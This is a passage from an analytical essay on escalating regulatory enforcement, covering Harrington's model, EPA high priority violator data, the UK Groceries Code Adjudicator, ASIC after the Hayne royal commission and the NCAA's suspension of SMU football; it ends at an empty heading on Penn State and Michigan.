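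## Escalating enforcement under the US Clean Air Act

Companies' responses to escalation are better documented for air pollution than for tax. American regulators keep files on inspections, violations and fines at more than 100,000 industrial plants, and economists have used them to estimate the effect of penalties that rise with a plant's record of violations.

The research grew out of a puzzle that the economist Winston Harrington described in 1988 in *Enforcement Leverage When Penalties Are Restricted*. Heyes and Rickman, in *Regulatory dealing*, reduce it to three facts. EPA rarely pursued the violations it observed. When it did, the expected penalty was small compared with the cost of complying. Yet firms complied a significant portion of the time, although a firm that weighed only the next penalty against the cost of complying would never have complied.

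### Harrington's two groups

Harrington answered that firms look beyond the next fine. In his model, the regulator sorts firms into two groups by their record. It inspects one group rarely and punishes it lightly, and inspects the other often and punishes it more heavily. A firm caught violating in the light group moves to the heavy one, and a firm that passes inspection in the heavy group can return to the light one. Inspection results trigger these moves, which are authorised in advance.

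As a hypothetical example, suppose compliance costs a plant 10 per quarter. The regulator inspects each plant in the light group once every ten quarters on average, and moves violators to the heavy group without fining them. In the heavy group, it inspects each plant every other quarter on average, fines violators 15, and returns any plant that passes to the light group. The expected fine in the heavy group is 7.5 per quarter, which is less than the cost of complying, so a plant that considered only one quarter at a time would violate in both groups.

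A plant that thinks about the long run has three plans to compare.

| Plan | What the plant pays | Average cost per quarter |
|---|---|---|
| Always comply | 10 every quarter | 10 |
| Always violate | Expected fines of 7.5, since it ends up in the heavy group for good | 7.5 |
| Violate in the light group, comply in the heavy group | Nothing for about ten quarters, then 10 for about two | 1.7 |

The last plan is by far the cheapest. The fine alone would not make the plant comply in the heavy group, but it complies because doing so also gets it released from the group. The regulator collects no fines. If it had spread the same number of inspections evenly, at one every six quarters, the expected fine would have been 2.5 and the plant would never have complied.

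This plant still complies in only two quarters out of twelve, which does little to explain widespread compliance. The regulator can increase compliance by releasing plants from the heavy group more slowly. If only one in five passed inspections earned release, the plant would spend about ten quarters in each group and comply half the time, at an average cost of 5 per quarter. It would still prefer that to violating all the time. But if release becomes so slow that the cycle costs more than 7.5 per quarter, the plant will stay in the heavy group and pay the fines. With these numbers, the regulator cannot get it to comply more than three-quarters of the time.

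The threat of being moved to the heavy group starts to deter plants in the light group once the heavy group is unpleasant even for a plant that obeys. Inspections can interrupt production, and a bad record can turn the neighbours against a plant. Suppose this burden comes to 12 per quarter, with release still slow. A plant that violates in the light group pays nothing for ten quarters and then 22 (the burden plus 10 for compliance) for ten quarters, an average of 11. Complying from the start costs 10, so the plant complies. The regulator visits it once every ten quarters, never fines it and never moves it, which fits the facts that puzzled Harrington. The heavy group deters this plant without ever containing it, as a reserve power is supposed to do.

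This deterrence works only if the plant believes the threat. If it thought the regulator would move only half of the violators it caught, it would expect twenty free quarters instead of ten. Violating would then cost 7.3 on average, and the plant would stop complying, even with the same fines and number of inspections.

Cason and Gangadharan (2006), in *An Experimental Study of Compliance and Leverage in Auditing and Regulatory Enforcement*, had laboratory participants move between two groups with different inspection rates and fines. Their compliance changed less sharply than Harrington's model predicts, and a simple model of bounded rationality, which assumes limits on how well people calculate, accounted for the difference. Raymond (1999), in *Enforcement leverage when penalties are restricted*, pointed out that Harrington's results depend heavily on assuming that all firms are identical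 and that their compliance costs are known, and may not hold otherwise.

Heyes and Rickman offer a different explanation of the puzzle. In their model, the agency tolerates violations in some contexts in exchange for more compliance in others, rather than as the first step in escalating enforcement. Both explanations fit the same three facts, so choosing between them requires records that follow individual plants over time.

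### From inspection to high priority status

*Escalation of Scrutiny* (Blundell, Gowrisankaran and Langer, 2020) uses such records and begins with a large oil refinery in Texas that had committed only low-level violations until 2011. That year, during work to improve the plant's efficiency, a valve that should have been open was closed. Pressure built up in a pipeline, which leaked benzene and other organic compounds. Regulators made the refinery a *high priority violator*, a status for plants with particularly serious or repeated violations. In 2012 it had another small release, much like its earlier ones, but the fine was double because of its status. The closer scrutiny and higher fines continued until the refinery had made two investments in pollution control and monitoring. It left high priority status in 2013.

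The refinery had faced escalating enforcement under a system that applied to industrial plants across the country. EPA designed the system, but state agencies and EPA's regional offices did much of the enforcement. All plants could expect regular inspections, whose frequency depended partly on plant size and on whether local air met national standards. A plant became a violator if an inspector found a violation or the plant reported one itself. It then faced more inspections, which could uncover further violations, and it returned to compliance only after resolving all of them.

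Fines depended on the harm the violation did or could have done and on how much the plant had gained from it. Regulators could adjust them for the plant's history and ability to pay. EPA policy required regulators to treat similar violators alike, so they could not fine one plant more than another on the belief that compliance would cost it more.

High priority status was the highest level of enforcement. Some triggers left little room for judgement, such as failing to obtain a required construction permit, while others were open to interpretation, such as any violation by a "chronic or recalcitrant violator". A plant with this status faced more inspections and higher fines, and both the plant and EPA had to meet deadlines. To lose the status, a plant had to resolve every outstanding violation, including minor ones that would not have triggered it.

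EPA also kept a watch list of high priority violators that were slow to fix their problems. It intended the list for internal use, but reporters obtained it through freedom of information requests and published it. Local politicians and environmental groups then paid more attention to the listed plants, which appears to have made being listed worse for them.

The table gives quarterly rates for 2007 to 2013, from a 2019 draft by Blundell and colleagues. The average fine includes plants that paid nothing.

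| | In compliance | Regular violator | High priority violator |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chance of an inspection | 8.5% | 23.4% | 39.6% |
| Chance of a fine | 0.15% | 2.75% | 11.9% |
| Average fine | $40 | $610 | $8,050 |
| Chance of moving to high priority status | 0.14% | 1.64% | n/a |
| Chance of a large investment in pollution control | n/a | 4.9% | 17.5% |

These are observed rates and do not depend on a model. High priority violators faced fines about thirteen times higher than regular violators did, although their pollution damage was only about 1.7 times as great. They were also more than three times as likely to invest. But the comparison cannot show that escalation caused the investment, because plants with worse problems would both attract more enforcement and have more to repair.

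Of the 107,705 plants in the study, 88.4 percent were never out of compliance, 7.4 percent were regular violators at some point but never reached high priority status, and 4.2 percent spent at least one quarter in that status. Actual compliance may have been somewhat lower, because Blundell and colleagues followed earlier researchers in trusting what plants reported about themselves. They also counted a plant as compliant if its inspection was overdue but nothing pointed to a violation.

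### Inferring what enforcement costs a plant

To measure how much the escalation achieved, the economists needed to know what plants would have done without it. Nobody had run an experiment to test this, so they built a model of a plant's decisions and used it to simulate other policies.

In the model, violations occur by chance, as at the refinery. A plant in violation then decides each quarter whether to make a large investment that will probably fix the problem. The files do not record investments, so the researchers inferred them, mostly from codes showing that regulators considered a violation resolved. They checked these inferences against Texas records of pollution-control equipment. Among plants in both datasets, 45 percent of the inferred investments had a matching change in equipment within four quarters.

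They then estimated what a plant in each region, industry and status could expect from regulators if it invested and if it did not, and inferred the costs that would explain the plants' choices. In the simplest case, if plants invest only when doing so lowers their expected future fines by at least $450,000, investing must cost them about as much as a $450,000 fine. The researchers could separate the cost of fines from the cost of inspections because some regions and industries raised fines steeply for high priority violators while others mainly raised inspections.

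Plants clearly differed. About 30 percent of investments were followed by another at the same plant within six quarters, compared with the 2.3 percent expected if investments were spread at random. The researchers therefore considered 10,001 possible combinations of costs and estimated how common each was among plants. Six combinations covered nearly 98 percent of plants. For the most common type, with 44 percent of plants, an investment was equivalent to a fine of $450,000, an inspection to $37,400, and a quarter in high priority status to $5,600. For the next most common type, with 17 percent, an investment was equivalent to only $218,300, but a quarter in high priority status to $38,500. So high priority status itself seems to have burdened most plants, beyond the fines and inspections that came with it, though usually much less than an investment did.

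### Simulating enforcement without escalation

Using these costs, Blundell and colleagues simulated how plants would behave in the long run under different fines. Under flat fines, a high priority violator paid the same as any other violator in its region and industry with a similar potential for harm. The flat-fine simulations also removed the separate burden of high priority status. Fines and damage in the table are averages per plant per quarter, including plants in compliance.

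| Simulated policy | Share in high priority status | Average fine | Pollution damage |
|---|---|---|---|
| Existing escalation | 1.4% | $320 | $1.53 million |
| Flat fines, same total fines | 30.8% | $320 | $4.04 million |
| Flat fines, same pollution damage | 2.8% | $1,980 | $1.53 million |
| Double fines for high priority violators | 1.0% | $360 | $1.48 million |
| Fines equal to the extra damage from violating | 1.7% | $55,240 | $1.32 million |

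Removing escalation while collecting the same amount in fines raised pollution damage by 164 percent. Without escalation, keeping pollution damage at its original level required 519 percent more in fines. In the first case, plants invested only slightly less often, in 0.47 percent of quarters instead of 0.54 percent, but damage rose because of which plants invested and when. With flat fines, far more plants remained in violation and accumulated in high priority status, where they would have faced a higher fine under escalation.

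Both results come from the model, and the one on pollution is much less certain. When the researchers assumed that all plants had the same costs, removing escalation raised pollution damage from $1.54 million to only $1.87 million, or about 21 percent. Most of the 164 percent increase therefore comes from allowing plants' costs to differ. Allowing for these differences is more realistic, but the resulting estimate of $4.04 million has a standard error of $1.19 million. The result on fines is more certain, because even with identical plants, average fines had to rise from $320 to $1,510 to keep pollution the same.

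Differences between plants may invalidate Harrington's original result, as Raymond objects, but in these estimates they make escalation more valuable, because the regulator cannot tell in advance which plants will find repairs expensive. A low fine is enough to make some plants invest, and the regulator can reserve heavier fines for those that still do not.

The simulations also assumed that plants knew roughly what regulators would do next and that regulators would go on inspecting violators exactly as before. The researchers could match only 59 percent of their observations for 2008 and 2011 to emissions records, so they used average pollution for groups of plants. They also could not observe small improvements in how plants operated. If plants make more of these improvements when fines escalate, the study understates the value of escalation.

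The last two rows of the table give the effects of more severe sanctions. Doubling the fines for high priority violators cut pollution damage by only about 3 percent. Charging violators for the full damage they did cut it by about 14 percent, but average fines were 173 times higher. If imposing fines had no drawbacks for the regulator, the current ladder would be too lenient. But legal caps, bankruptcy law and politics limit what EPA can charge, and escalation lets it get more compliance out of the fines it can impose.

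### Limits as evidence for unused powers

The middle steps of this ladder appear to have worked far better than the small, certain punishments in the HOPE trial. One possible reason is that a plant can often end its violation by making an investment, which a probationer with a drug problem cannot do. However, the HOPE trial used random assignment, while the pollution study relied on a model.

The study also cannot show whether fear of high priority status prevented first violations. Its model treats violations as chance events, so it estimates only how quickly plants repair a problem once they have one. Plants that always complied did not contribute to the estimates of enforcement costs. They may have complied because they feared escalation, as in the example with the extra burden, or because it was the law, as Braithwaite would expect of most firms.

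About 4,500 plants spent time in high priority status in less than seven years, so a plant manager could learn what it involved from a neighbour or an industry lawyer, and firms had good reason to find the threat credible. The researchers did not simulate plant closures, and they noted that driving plants out of business for small infractions would undermine political support for EPA and the Clean Air Act. Their findings are good evidence for escalation that firms regularly see regulators use, but they don't show much about whether a power to close plants would deter anyone if EPA never used it.

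### Changes to the ladder since 2014

EPA changed the ladder soon after the study period. Its *Timely and Appropriate Enforcement Response to High Priority Violations* (2014) replaced the 1998 policy, and the agency dropped its watch list. According to the law firm Dykema's *Clean Air Act Revision Makes Two Major Changes to Policy* (2014), six categories replaced a complicated matrix for identifying high priority violations, and regulators had to act on them faster. The campaign group Environmental Integrity Project objected that only violations lasting at least seven days now counted as high priority, although a refinery can release large amounts of toxic gas much faster than that. The leak that put the Texas refinery on the top step might not have qualified if it had been short.

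The 2014 policy is still on EPA's list of air enforcement policies, but the agency's use of its powers changed considerably in 2025. In a memo of 5 December 2025, quoted in ZNetwork's *Under Trump, EPA’s Enforcement of Environmental Laws Collapses, Report Finds*, the senior EPA official Craig Pritzlaff told enforcement staff that, except in emergencies, they should use formal enforcement only where helping firms comply or informal measures could not achieve rapid compliance. This instruction resembles Braithwaite's pyramid, but by several measures federal enforcers were escalating beyond its base much less often than before.

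The Environmental Integrity Project found that the Justice Department, which sues polluters on EPA's behalf, filed only 16 civil cases in the first year of President Trump's second term, down from 86 in the first year of his first. NPR's *Trump's EPA issues record low legal actions against polluters, watchdog group finds* (2026) reports that at least a third of the lawyers in the department's environment division had left within a year. Administrative penalties, a lower step of enforcement that EPA can take without a lawsuit, fell much less. They totaled $41 million through September 2025, $8 million less than in the same period of President Biden's first year, after adjusting for inflation.

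For the Clean Air Act alone, Public Employees for Environmental Responsibility, another watchdog group, counted one court settlement over about a year. Common Dreams' *Corporate Polluters Running Rampant Under Trump* reports 26 in the first year of Trump's first term and 22 in Biden's first year. The watchdog group also found more than 400 high priority sources against which regulators had taken no enforcement action, and 2,374 major sources of air pollution that had not had a full evaluation in at least five years. Some of this neglect predates the current administration, since most of those five years fell before it. The New Republic's *The Quiet Way Trump Has Made Life Easier for Polluters* reports that a third group, the Environmental Data and Governance Initiative, found that inspections for air pollution and waste fell by 14 percent in 2025.

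EPA's press secretary told NPR that the Environmental Integrity Project's report was erroneous and that the agency had concluded more cases in the administration's first year than in Biden's last year. Both claims about the number of cases could be true, since a case that EPA concludes in 2025 may have begun years earlier. New cases are a better guide to what a plant that violates the law today can expect. The Environmental Integrity Project accepts that one year is a short period to judge enforcement by.

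If plants conclude that high priority status no longer has consequences, Harrington's model predicts that some will stop complying even where inspections continue. The laboratory results suggest a more gradual decline in compliance, and plants in states with active state regulators may notice little difference. *The Trump EPA Is a Toothless Friend of Polluting Industries, Analysis Shows* (Aldhous, 2026) reports that critics fear lasting effects on public health. The national emissions inventory that Blundell and colleagues used measures pollution only every third year, so an effect on emissions could take time to appear in it.

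## Two regulators that seldom used their strongest powers

When a regulator rarely takes firms to court, the firms may be behaving well or may no longer fear enforcement, and the enforcement figures look the same in both cases. Official reviews of two regulators with long records of restraint reached opposite conclusions. The Groceries Code Adjudicator, which polices how large British supermarkets treat their suppliers, has never fined a retailer, and a government review in 2026 found it broadly effective. The Australian Securities and Investments Commission (ASIC), which regulates companies and financial services, preferred to settle with banks rather than sue them, and a royal commission condemned it for this in 2019.

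### How the adjudicator escalates

In 2008 the UK's Competition Commission found that some large retailers were shifting excessive risks and unexpected costs on to their suppliers. A binding code followed in 2010. Among other things, it requires retailers to pay on time and to give reasonable notice before they change a supply agreement or stop stocking a product. It now applies to 14 retailers, each with UK grocery sales of more than £1 billion a year. Parliament created the adjudicator in 2013 to enforce the code. The adjudicator is a single official, currently Mark White, who has a staff of about nine.

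The Groceries Code Adjudicator's *Annual Report and Accounts* (2026) describes three stages of escalation. Each retailer employs a compliance officer who does not report to its buying teams. The Adjudicator first tells this officer about a problem, without naming the suppliers who raised it. He then asks the officer to investigate and report back. If suppliers keep having the same problem, he can publish formal guidance or open an investigation. If an investigation finds a breach, he can make recommendations, order the retailer to publish details of the breach or, in the most serious cases, impose a fine.

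Retailers therefore know the order of escalation in advance, as Braithwaite recommends. But meeting the trigger for an investigation does not guarantee one, because White must also decide that investigating would be proportionate.

The power to fine took effect on 6 April 2015, with a maximum of 1 percent of a retailer's UK turnover. The law firm Gowling WLG pointed out that this includes all UK turnover, not only grocery sales. Even the smallest retailer under the code could face a fine of £10 million. For a supermarket that makes a profit of 3 percent on sales, the maximum fine would take a third of a year's profit. That would hurt the supermarket but not close it, whereas some of Braithwaite's benign big guns could close a business.

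Most problems end well before that point. When Tesco introduced a fee for suppliers on each item sold online, the adjudicator intervened, and Tesco confirmed that the fee was voluntary and that it would not penalise suppliers who refused. Respondents to the Department for Business and Trade's *Statutory Review of the Groceries Code Adjudicator* (2026) cited this as a quick result without a formal investigation.

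### Three investigations and no fines

The first investigation, into Tesco, was already under way when the power to fine began. In January 2016 the first adjudicator, Christine Tacon, found that Tesco had seriously broken the code by delaying payments to suppliers. She could not fine the company because the new power covered only breaches after 5 April 2015. The case ended in recommendations and much bad publicity for Tesco.

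The adjudicator investigated Co-op in 2018 and found the following March that it had stopped stocking products and changed suppliers' terms without reasonable notice. She could have fined Co-op, but again she only made recommendations. Co-op had by then begun refunding suppliers, and the adjudicator keeps fines for the most serious cases. By 2024 Co-op had the best compliance score of any retailer in the adjudicator's survey, at 98 percent.

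The third investigation followed a public threat. Amazon came under the code in March 2022, and in the 2024 survey only 47 percent of its suppliers said that it mostly or consistently complied. White said he would "not hesitate to launch a formal investigation" if one was appropriate and necessary (Fortune, 2024). Amazon made some changes and its score rose to 66 percent in 2025, but White opened an investigation on 20 June that year. He had reasonable grounds to suspect that Amazon had delayed payments at times since the day it came under the code, according to the notice of investigation (Groceries Code Adjudicator, 2025).

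The investigation was still open in July 2026, when White told suppliers in the Groceries Code Adjudicator's *Edition 44* (2026) that he was analysing the evidence. By the autumn, the news featured on his website included no outcome.

The adjudicator's publications indicate that no retailer has paid a fine under the code. In 2025 a member of the public asked for the office's "reasons for no fines". In its reply, *Request for information on enforcement of the Groceries Code* (2025), the adjudicator did not dispute that there had been none. It referred the person to a paragraph of the Co-op report and called this the only investigation completed since the power to fine began. That overlooks the Tesco investigation, which also ended after the power began. But Tesco's breaches were earlier, so Co-op is the only completed case in which the adjudicator could have imposed a fine.

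### What suppliers report

The adjudicator has commissioned a yearly survey of suppliers since 2014. The compliance score in the table is the share of a retailer's suppliers who say the retailer mostly or consistently follows the code, averaged across retailers.

| Survey | Suppliers reporting any breach of the code | Average compliance score | Suppliers willing to report a problem to the adjudicator |
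|---|---|---|---|
| 2014 | 79% | 73% | 38% |
| 2022 | 35% | n/a | 55% |
| 2023 | 36% | 92% | 58% |
| 2024 | 33% | 91% | 59% |
| 2025 | 30% | 93% | 59% |
| 2026 | 32% | 92% | 60% |

White credits the power to fine with part of this improvement. In the Groceries Code Adjudicator's *Response* (2025) to the government review, he wrote that the possibility of a penalty makes retailers more likely to cooperate. He also opposed any limit on the evidence he may use to open an investigation, arguing that retailers would then see an investigation as less likely. His argument about credibility comes from experience of holding the power, but he also has an interest in keeping it.

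The survey results are not enough to confirm that he is right about fines. The survey began in 2014 and the power to fine began in April 2015, so at most two surveys came before the power, too few to establish an earlier trend. In an earlier submission, the Groceries Code Adjudicator called the improvement since the first survey steady, which doesn't suggest a sudden change when the power began. By 2019 the lowest-scoring retailer had 81 percent, compared with 58 percent in the first survey. The survey also has no comparison group, because it covers only retailers that can be fined.

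Publicity may explain as much as the fine. The law firm Burges Salmon observed in 2015, before the new power took effect, that the exposure of Tesco had made other retailers think twice. The annual survey also ranks all 14 retailers by name, and retailers told the government review that they wanted to improve their scores. The adjudicator's routine work may also have helped. In 2024–25 the office held 84 meetings with retailers, and some retailers said its attention had led them to review their systems. A firm that was paying late because of a bad invoicing system might fix it after such a meeting without thinking about fines.

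Part of the decline may come from changes in who answers the survey. White has raised the number of respondents from about 1,500 to about 2,500 since his appointment, and if the new ones have fewer grievances, the share reporting breaches would fall without any retailer behaving better. Suppliers that a retailer has dropped may also stop answering. Other changes probably raised the share. Amazon's arrival pushed up the 2023 figure, and suppliers said that inflation had made some retailers behave worse, so the fall to 30 percent in 2025 came in difficult conditions.

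A more serious worry is that suppliers may be too afraid to report problems. Of the suppliers who would not report a problem to the adjudicator or were unsure, 38 percent thought the retailer would find out and their business would suffer. In 2025, 28 percent of suppliers who had raised a problem directly with a retailer said the relationship had suffered. But growing fear is a poor explanation for the fall in reported breaches, because willingness to report rose from 38 to 60 percent over the same period.

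A retailer can also score well on compliance while many of its suppliers resent it. In 2026, about 91 percent of Asda's suppliers said it mostly or consistently followed the code, but only 64 percent agreed that it dealt with them fairly, in good faith and without duress.

Amazon's case comes closest to a before-and-after test of a threat. Its score rose by 19 points after White's warning and before he opened the investigation. But 2024 was an unusually bad year for Amazon, so some recovery was likely anyway, and the gain compared with 2023 was only 7 points. The warning also did not remove White's suspicions about late payment, which the investigation was about. In the first survey after he opened it, the share of suppliers reporting payment delays across all retailers rose from 11 to 14 percent.

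The survey is good evidence that retailers treat suppliers better than they did in 2014. It also shows that retailers could improve this much without a single fine. It is unknown whether they would have improved as much if the adjudicator had never had the power to fine.

Respondents to the government review disagreed about this restraint. Of the 55 responses, 11 came from the retailers, who mostly praised the collaborative approach. Several charities and some suppliers wanted more investigations and more visible enforcement. The government sided mainly with the retailers, but asked the adjudicator to consider the concerns about his limited use of investigations. Regulated firms can be expected to like being spared formal action, so their approval is weak evidence that the approach works.

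### Negotiated outcomes at ASIC

ASIC had stronger powers than the adjudicator. It could seek penalties in court, ban individuals from the industry and suspend or cancel a financial firm's licence, but for years it mostly negotiated. Its preferred tools included the enforceable undertaking, a promise by the firm that a court can enforce, and the infringement notice, which lets a firm pay a set penalty without a trial.

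In December 2017 the Australian government appointed Kenneth Hayne, a former High Court judge, to lead a royal commission, a public inquiry that can compel witnesses and documents. The hearings in 2018 revealed widespread misconduct by banks and financial advisers. Some had charged customers for advice they never gave, and a few had kept charging customers who had died.

Hayne's *Final Report* (2019) primarily blamed the firms, but it also criticized ASIC. According to a University of Queensland summary, ASIC had rarely gone to court, and the separate regulator responsible for bank stability had never done so. Hayne described a "deeply entrenched culture of negotiating outcomes" at ASIC, as quoted by the trade publication InvestorDaily, and contrasted this with publicly denouncing and punishing wrongdoing. He accepted that ASIC had an enormous remit, but not that a shortage of resources justified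 trying to settle every case by agreement.

He also argued that compensation alone does not deter profitable misconduct. The New Daily (2018), writing about his interim report, had similarly argued that breaking the law becomes a cost of business if a negotiated penalty is smaller than the profit.

Suppose a bank gains 10 by overcharging customers, and ASIC detects half of such cases. If the bank only has to repay the 10 when ASIC catches it, it still gains 5 on average. Adding a negotiated penalty of 5 reduces the average gain to 2.5, so overcharging still pays.

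Now suppose a court would add a penalty of 40 to the repayment. The bank expects ASIC to go to court in a fraction *r* of the cases it detects and to accept repayment alone in the others. Overcharging stops paying when

0.5 × (10 + 40*r*)

exceeds 10, which requires *r* to be more than a quarter. ASIC could settle almost three-quarters of its cases and still deter the bank. But a bank that has watched ASIC settle year after year will put *r* close to zero, and then the court's powers add almost nothing to the threat.

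### The rise and fall of "why not litigate?"

Hayne wanted ASIC staff to begin each case by asking "why not litigate?" Corporate Compliance Insights explained that where ASIC had a reasonable prospect of proving that a firm had broken the law, it should start from the position that a court decides the consequences. ASIC could still settle, and it did not have to be sure of winning before it sued, but staff would now have to justify keeping a case out of court.

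ASIC had begun to change before the final report appeared in February 2019. In its response to the report, ASIC (2019) said it had already adopted the "why not litigate?" stance and begun reviewing its enforcement. Daniel Crennan, the deputy chair who led the review, recommended a separate enforcement office. The law firm Allens reported that he wanted the office to focus on deterrence, public denunciation and punishment through litigation. ASIC set up the office later in 2019 and brought more cases against large financial firms.

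A commentary published by the University of Sydney (2019) soon raised two objections. It argued that a big increase in litigation would need far more money and staff than ASIC had. It also accused Hayne of inconsistency, because he had asked firms to be open with their regulators, but firms that expect a lawsuit will be more careful about what they disclose. The second objection matters more for reserve powers, since a regulator that learns less from firms will detect less misconduct, which can cancel the effect of a more credible threat.

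A regulator that goes to court can also lose. ASIC sued Westpac, one of Australia's four largest banks, over how it had checked whether borrowers could afford their home loans. ASIC lost in 2019 and again on appeal in 2020. Hayne's test allowed for defeats like this, but every other bank can also learn from a defeat that the law requires less than the regulator had claimed.

ASIC dropped the slogan in 2021 under its new chair, Joseph Longo. That August, the government sent it a new statement of expectations, which emphasised Australia's economic recovery from the pandemic. ASIC kept suing banks, and in November it filed six cases against Westpac on a single day. Its stated default therefore changed more clearly than what a large bank could expect after serious misconduct. Critics still complained that ASIC was timid. The Parliament of Australia's *Enforcement outcomes and dispute resolution*,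 a chapter from a later Senate inquiry, is partly about concerns over how often ASIC took enforcement action and whether its sanctions were suitable.

More lawsuits do not by themselves show that banks behaved better, and Australia has no yearly survey of bank customers comparable to the grocery survey. Even a clear fall in misconduct after 2019 would be hard to attribute to ASIC's new attitude, because Parliament increased the maximum penalties for corporate misconduct that year and the large banks were selling many of the advice businesses that had caused the trouble.

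### Could the theory have failed?

Defenders of responsive regulation, the usual name for the approach built on Braithwaite's pyramid, can reply that ASIC never escalated and went on negotiating with firms that kept breaking the law. On this view, Hayne exposed ASIC's failure to apply the theory, and the remedy is to escalate as the theory always required.

The reply is fair. Braithwaite had already included that requirement in his 1990 paper, so he did not invent it later to rescue his theory. And even if cancelling a major bank's licence was unthinkable, ASIC had a usable middle step, which was to ask a court for a penalty.

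Even so, the reply makes the theory hard to test against the history of particular agencies. When a regulator seldom punishes, the theory's defenders can credit the threat if firms behave well, or say that the regulator should have escalated sooner if they behave badly. Both the adjudicator and ASIC can then be counted as support for the theory, although they produced opposite results.

A fair test would need to define in advance what counts as a failure of persuasion, then check whether firms improve when the regulator escalates. If a regulator escalated promptly and consistently and firms behaved no better, that would be evidence against the theory. The HOPE trial found something close to this for probationers, but American pollution records suggest that industrial plants do behave better when regulators escalate.

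The same vagueness causes a practical problem for regulators. An official who negotiated a settlement may believe it worked until the next breach, and will usually have a reason to give the firm one more chance. Hayne's question tried to prevent this by presuming that a provable breach belongs in court. That presumption conflicts with the pyramid, in which regulators start gently, and it could be wasteful for a minor first offence. A presumption that applied only to repeated or serious breaches would fit both views.

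The adjudicator's third stage is closer to such a rule, because suppliers' reports of the same problem give White a reason to escalate that does not depend on his opinion of the retailer.

### What separated the two regulators

The two verdicts rest on very different evidence. Grocery suppliers gave their opinions in a survey, while Hayne's staff searched for misconduct and could compel documents. A similar inquiry into supermarkets might find problems that the survey misses. But the regulators also operated in different conditions, some of which probably affected how well restraint worked.

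One difference between the regulators was how easily they could detect problems. A supplier knows when a supermarket has paid late, and more than 2,000 suppliers tell the adjudicator about their experiences every year. Bank customers may never notice a small fee for advice they never received. ASIC depended much more on banks to find and report their own breaches, so its settlements might rest on incomplete accounts of what the banks had done. Better information also helps a regulator decide when persuasion has failed. Amazon had the lowest score in the survey for years, and White did not have to rely on the company's own account of whether things were improving.

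The number of firms matters too. White can meet all 14 retailers several times a year, whereas ASIC supervises thousands of financial firms, as well as companies in every other industry. But this does not excuse how ASIC treated the largest banks, which were as few and as easy to find as the supermarkets. If having few targets were enough to make restraint work, it should have worked on those banks. ASIC's large remit better explains why it lacked staff for long cases than why it kept settling with the same few banks.

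The adjudicator's gentler measures are also more public than ASIC's. A retailer that treats suppliers badly can appear at the bottom of a published ranking before any formal action begins, and the press reports it. ASIC announced many of its settlements, but negotiating the announcement lets the firm try to influence how the public hears about its misconduct. This was part of Hayne's objection, because he thought deterrence required public denunciation as well as payment.

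Finally, retailers had seen the adjudicator act, whereas banks had seen ASIC reach one agreement after another. Daniels's warning about agencies that threaten and retreat applies to both regulators. The adjudicator's office opened no investigation for six years after the Co-op case, a gap that critics raised in Parliament. But White then threatened Amazon, the one case where he publicly committed himself, and carried out the threat within a year.

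White has so far shown retailers only that he will investigate, which is in the middle of his range of powers. No adjudicator has yet fined a retailer. If White finds that Amazon delayed payments over more than three years and again stops at recommendations, the other 13 retailers will have good reason to think they are unlikely to be fined whatever they do.

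## Sanctions that became harder to use after one use

If the groceries adjudicator fines Amazon, a second fine could become easier or harder to impose. Two American bodies became more reluctant to use their strongest sanction after using it against a prominent target, although their rules still allowed it.

### The suspension of SMU football

The National Collegiate Athletic Association (NCAA), an association of colleges rather than a government agency, makes and enforces the rules of American college sport. A college that wants to compete at the top level has to accept the NCAA's penalties. In the 1980s NCAA rules barred colleges from paying players beyond their scholarships, but wealthy supporters, known as boosters, often paid them anyway. In June 1985 the members voted 427 to 6 for a new penalty under which a college that committed two major violations within five years could lose its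 team for one or two seasons. The penalty soon became known as the death penalty.

The NCAA had already used this power before 1985, shutting down Kentucky's basketball team for the 1952–53 season and Southwestern Louisiana's for two seasons from 1973. The chair of its infractions committee explained in Sports Illustrated's *Shame on You, SMU* (1987) that from 1985, in certain cases, the committee had to use the power or say why it had not. The penalty was therefore neither fully optional nor mandatory in those cases.

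Southern Methodist University (SMU), in Dallas, voted against the rule. Two months later the NCAA put SMU's football programme on probation for the fourth time in 11 years, but the payments continued. A booster gave 13 players about $61,000 in total, and people as senior as the chairman of the university's board, a former governor of Texas, approved it. The threat of the new penalty did not stop the payments, even though SMU had more reason to fear it than any other college.

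On 25 February 1987 the committee cancelled SMU's 1987 season and its home games for 1988. It also barred the team from television and bowl games, the lucrative matches after the regular season, until 1989, and cut its new scholarships from 25 a year to 15. The NCAA's enforcement director, David Berst, had joined SMU in asking for a milder penalty.

Rival colleges then did much of the damage by recruiting SMU's players, who could transfer and play elsewhere immediately. Within days, more than 180 coaches had come to the campus. The university decided not to play at all in 1988. SMU had won three conference titles in the early 1980s, but it lost all 24 of its conference games from 1989 to 1991. When the conference broke up a few years later, four Texas colleges joined a stronger conference without SMU. CBS Sports' *30 years later* (2017) counted only three winning seasons since the penalty.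 The break-up, which scandals at other colleges helped cause, accounts for some of this decline. SMU eventually recovered, joining a leading conference in 2024 and reaching that season's national playoff.

### Why the NCAA spared later offenders

Daniels wrote that twenty other programmes qualified for the death penalty over the next fifteen years and that the NCAA spared them all. His figure comes from Sports Illustrated's *The Loneliest Losers* (2002), which counted 20 cases at 16 other colleges, in sports including basketball and wrestling, though a caption in the article says 22. About twenty years after the SMU case, Voice Media Group cited a later Washington Post count of 29, still without a suspension.

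Some of the people who made these decisions say SMU's fate influenced them. David Swank, who chaired the infractions committee from 1991 to 1999, said that seeing how long SMU took to recover made him want to reserve the penalty for the most serious cases.

Of the cases up to 2002, Alabama's football programme came closest to suspension. Its boosters had paid more than $150,000 to secure recruits, well over twice the sum at SMU, and the college was a repeat violator. In 2002 the committee put the programme on probation for five years, banned it from postseason games for two and took away 21 scholarships. The chair, Tom Yeager, said Alabama had escaped suspension because it reported many of the violations itself, it cooperated with investigators, and no senior officials were involved.

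Part of this contrast with SMU is doubtful. The 2002 article says SMU refused to cooperate fully, but the magazine's 1987 report said SMU had cooperated thoroughly and might otherwise have lost two seasons. If the earlier account is right, cooperation can't explain why only one of the colleges lost its team. The role of SMU's senior officials could still explain it, as could the committee's knowledge of what a suspension does.

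The NCAA could still use the power against small programmes. The Christian Science Monitor's *Five times the NCAA meted out a 'death penalty'* (2011) reported that the NCAA had banned only five programmes in any sport for a year or more. Besides SMU and the two early basketball teams, these were Morehouse College's soccer team and MacMurray College's tennis team, both in the 2000s. Neither brought in television money that other colleges relied on. Daniels asked whether the NCAA would have suspended Florida or Notre Dame in SMU's place, and the NCAA's later record suggests it would not have.

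The NCAA may also have had fewer violations to punish. CBS Sports counted 50 major infractions cases in top-level football in the 30 years after the SMU decision, compared with 102 in the 30 years before. Deterrence could explain the drop, but so could less detection, and there is no comparison group. The 20 cases that did not lead to suspension all involved colleges that had broken the rules again within five years, so the threat failed to deter many colleges.

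### Penn State and Michigan

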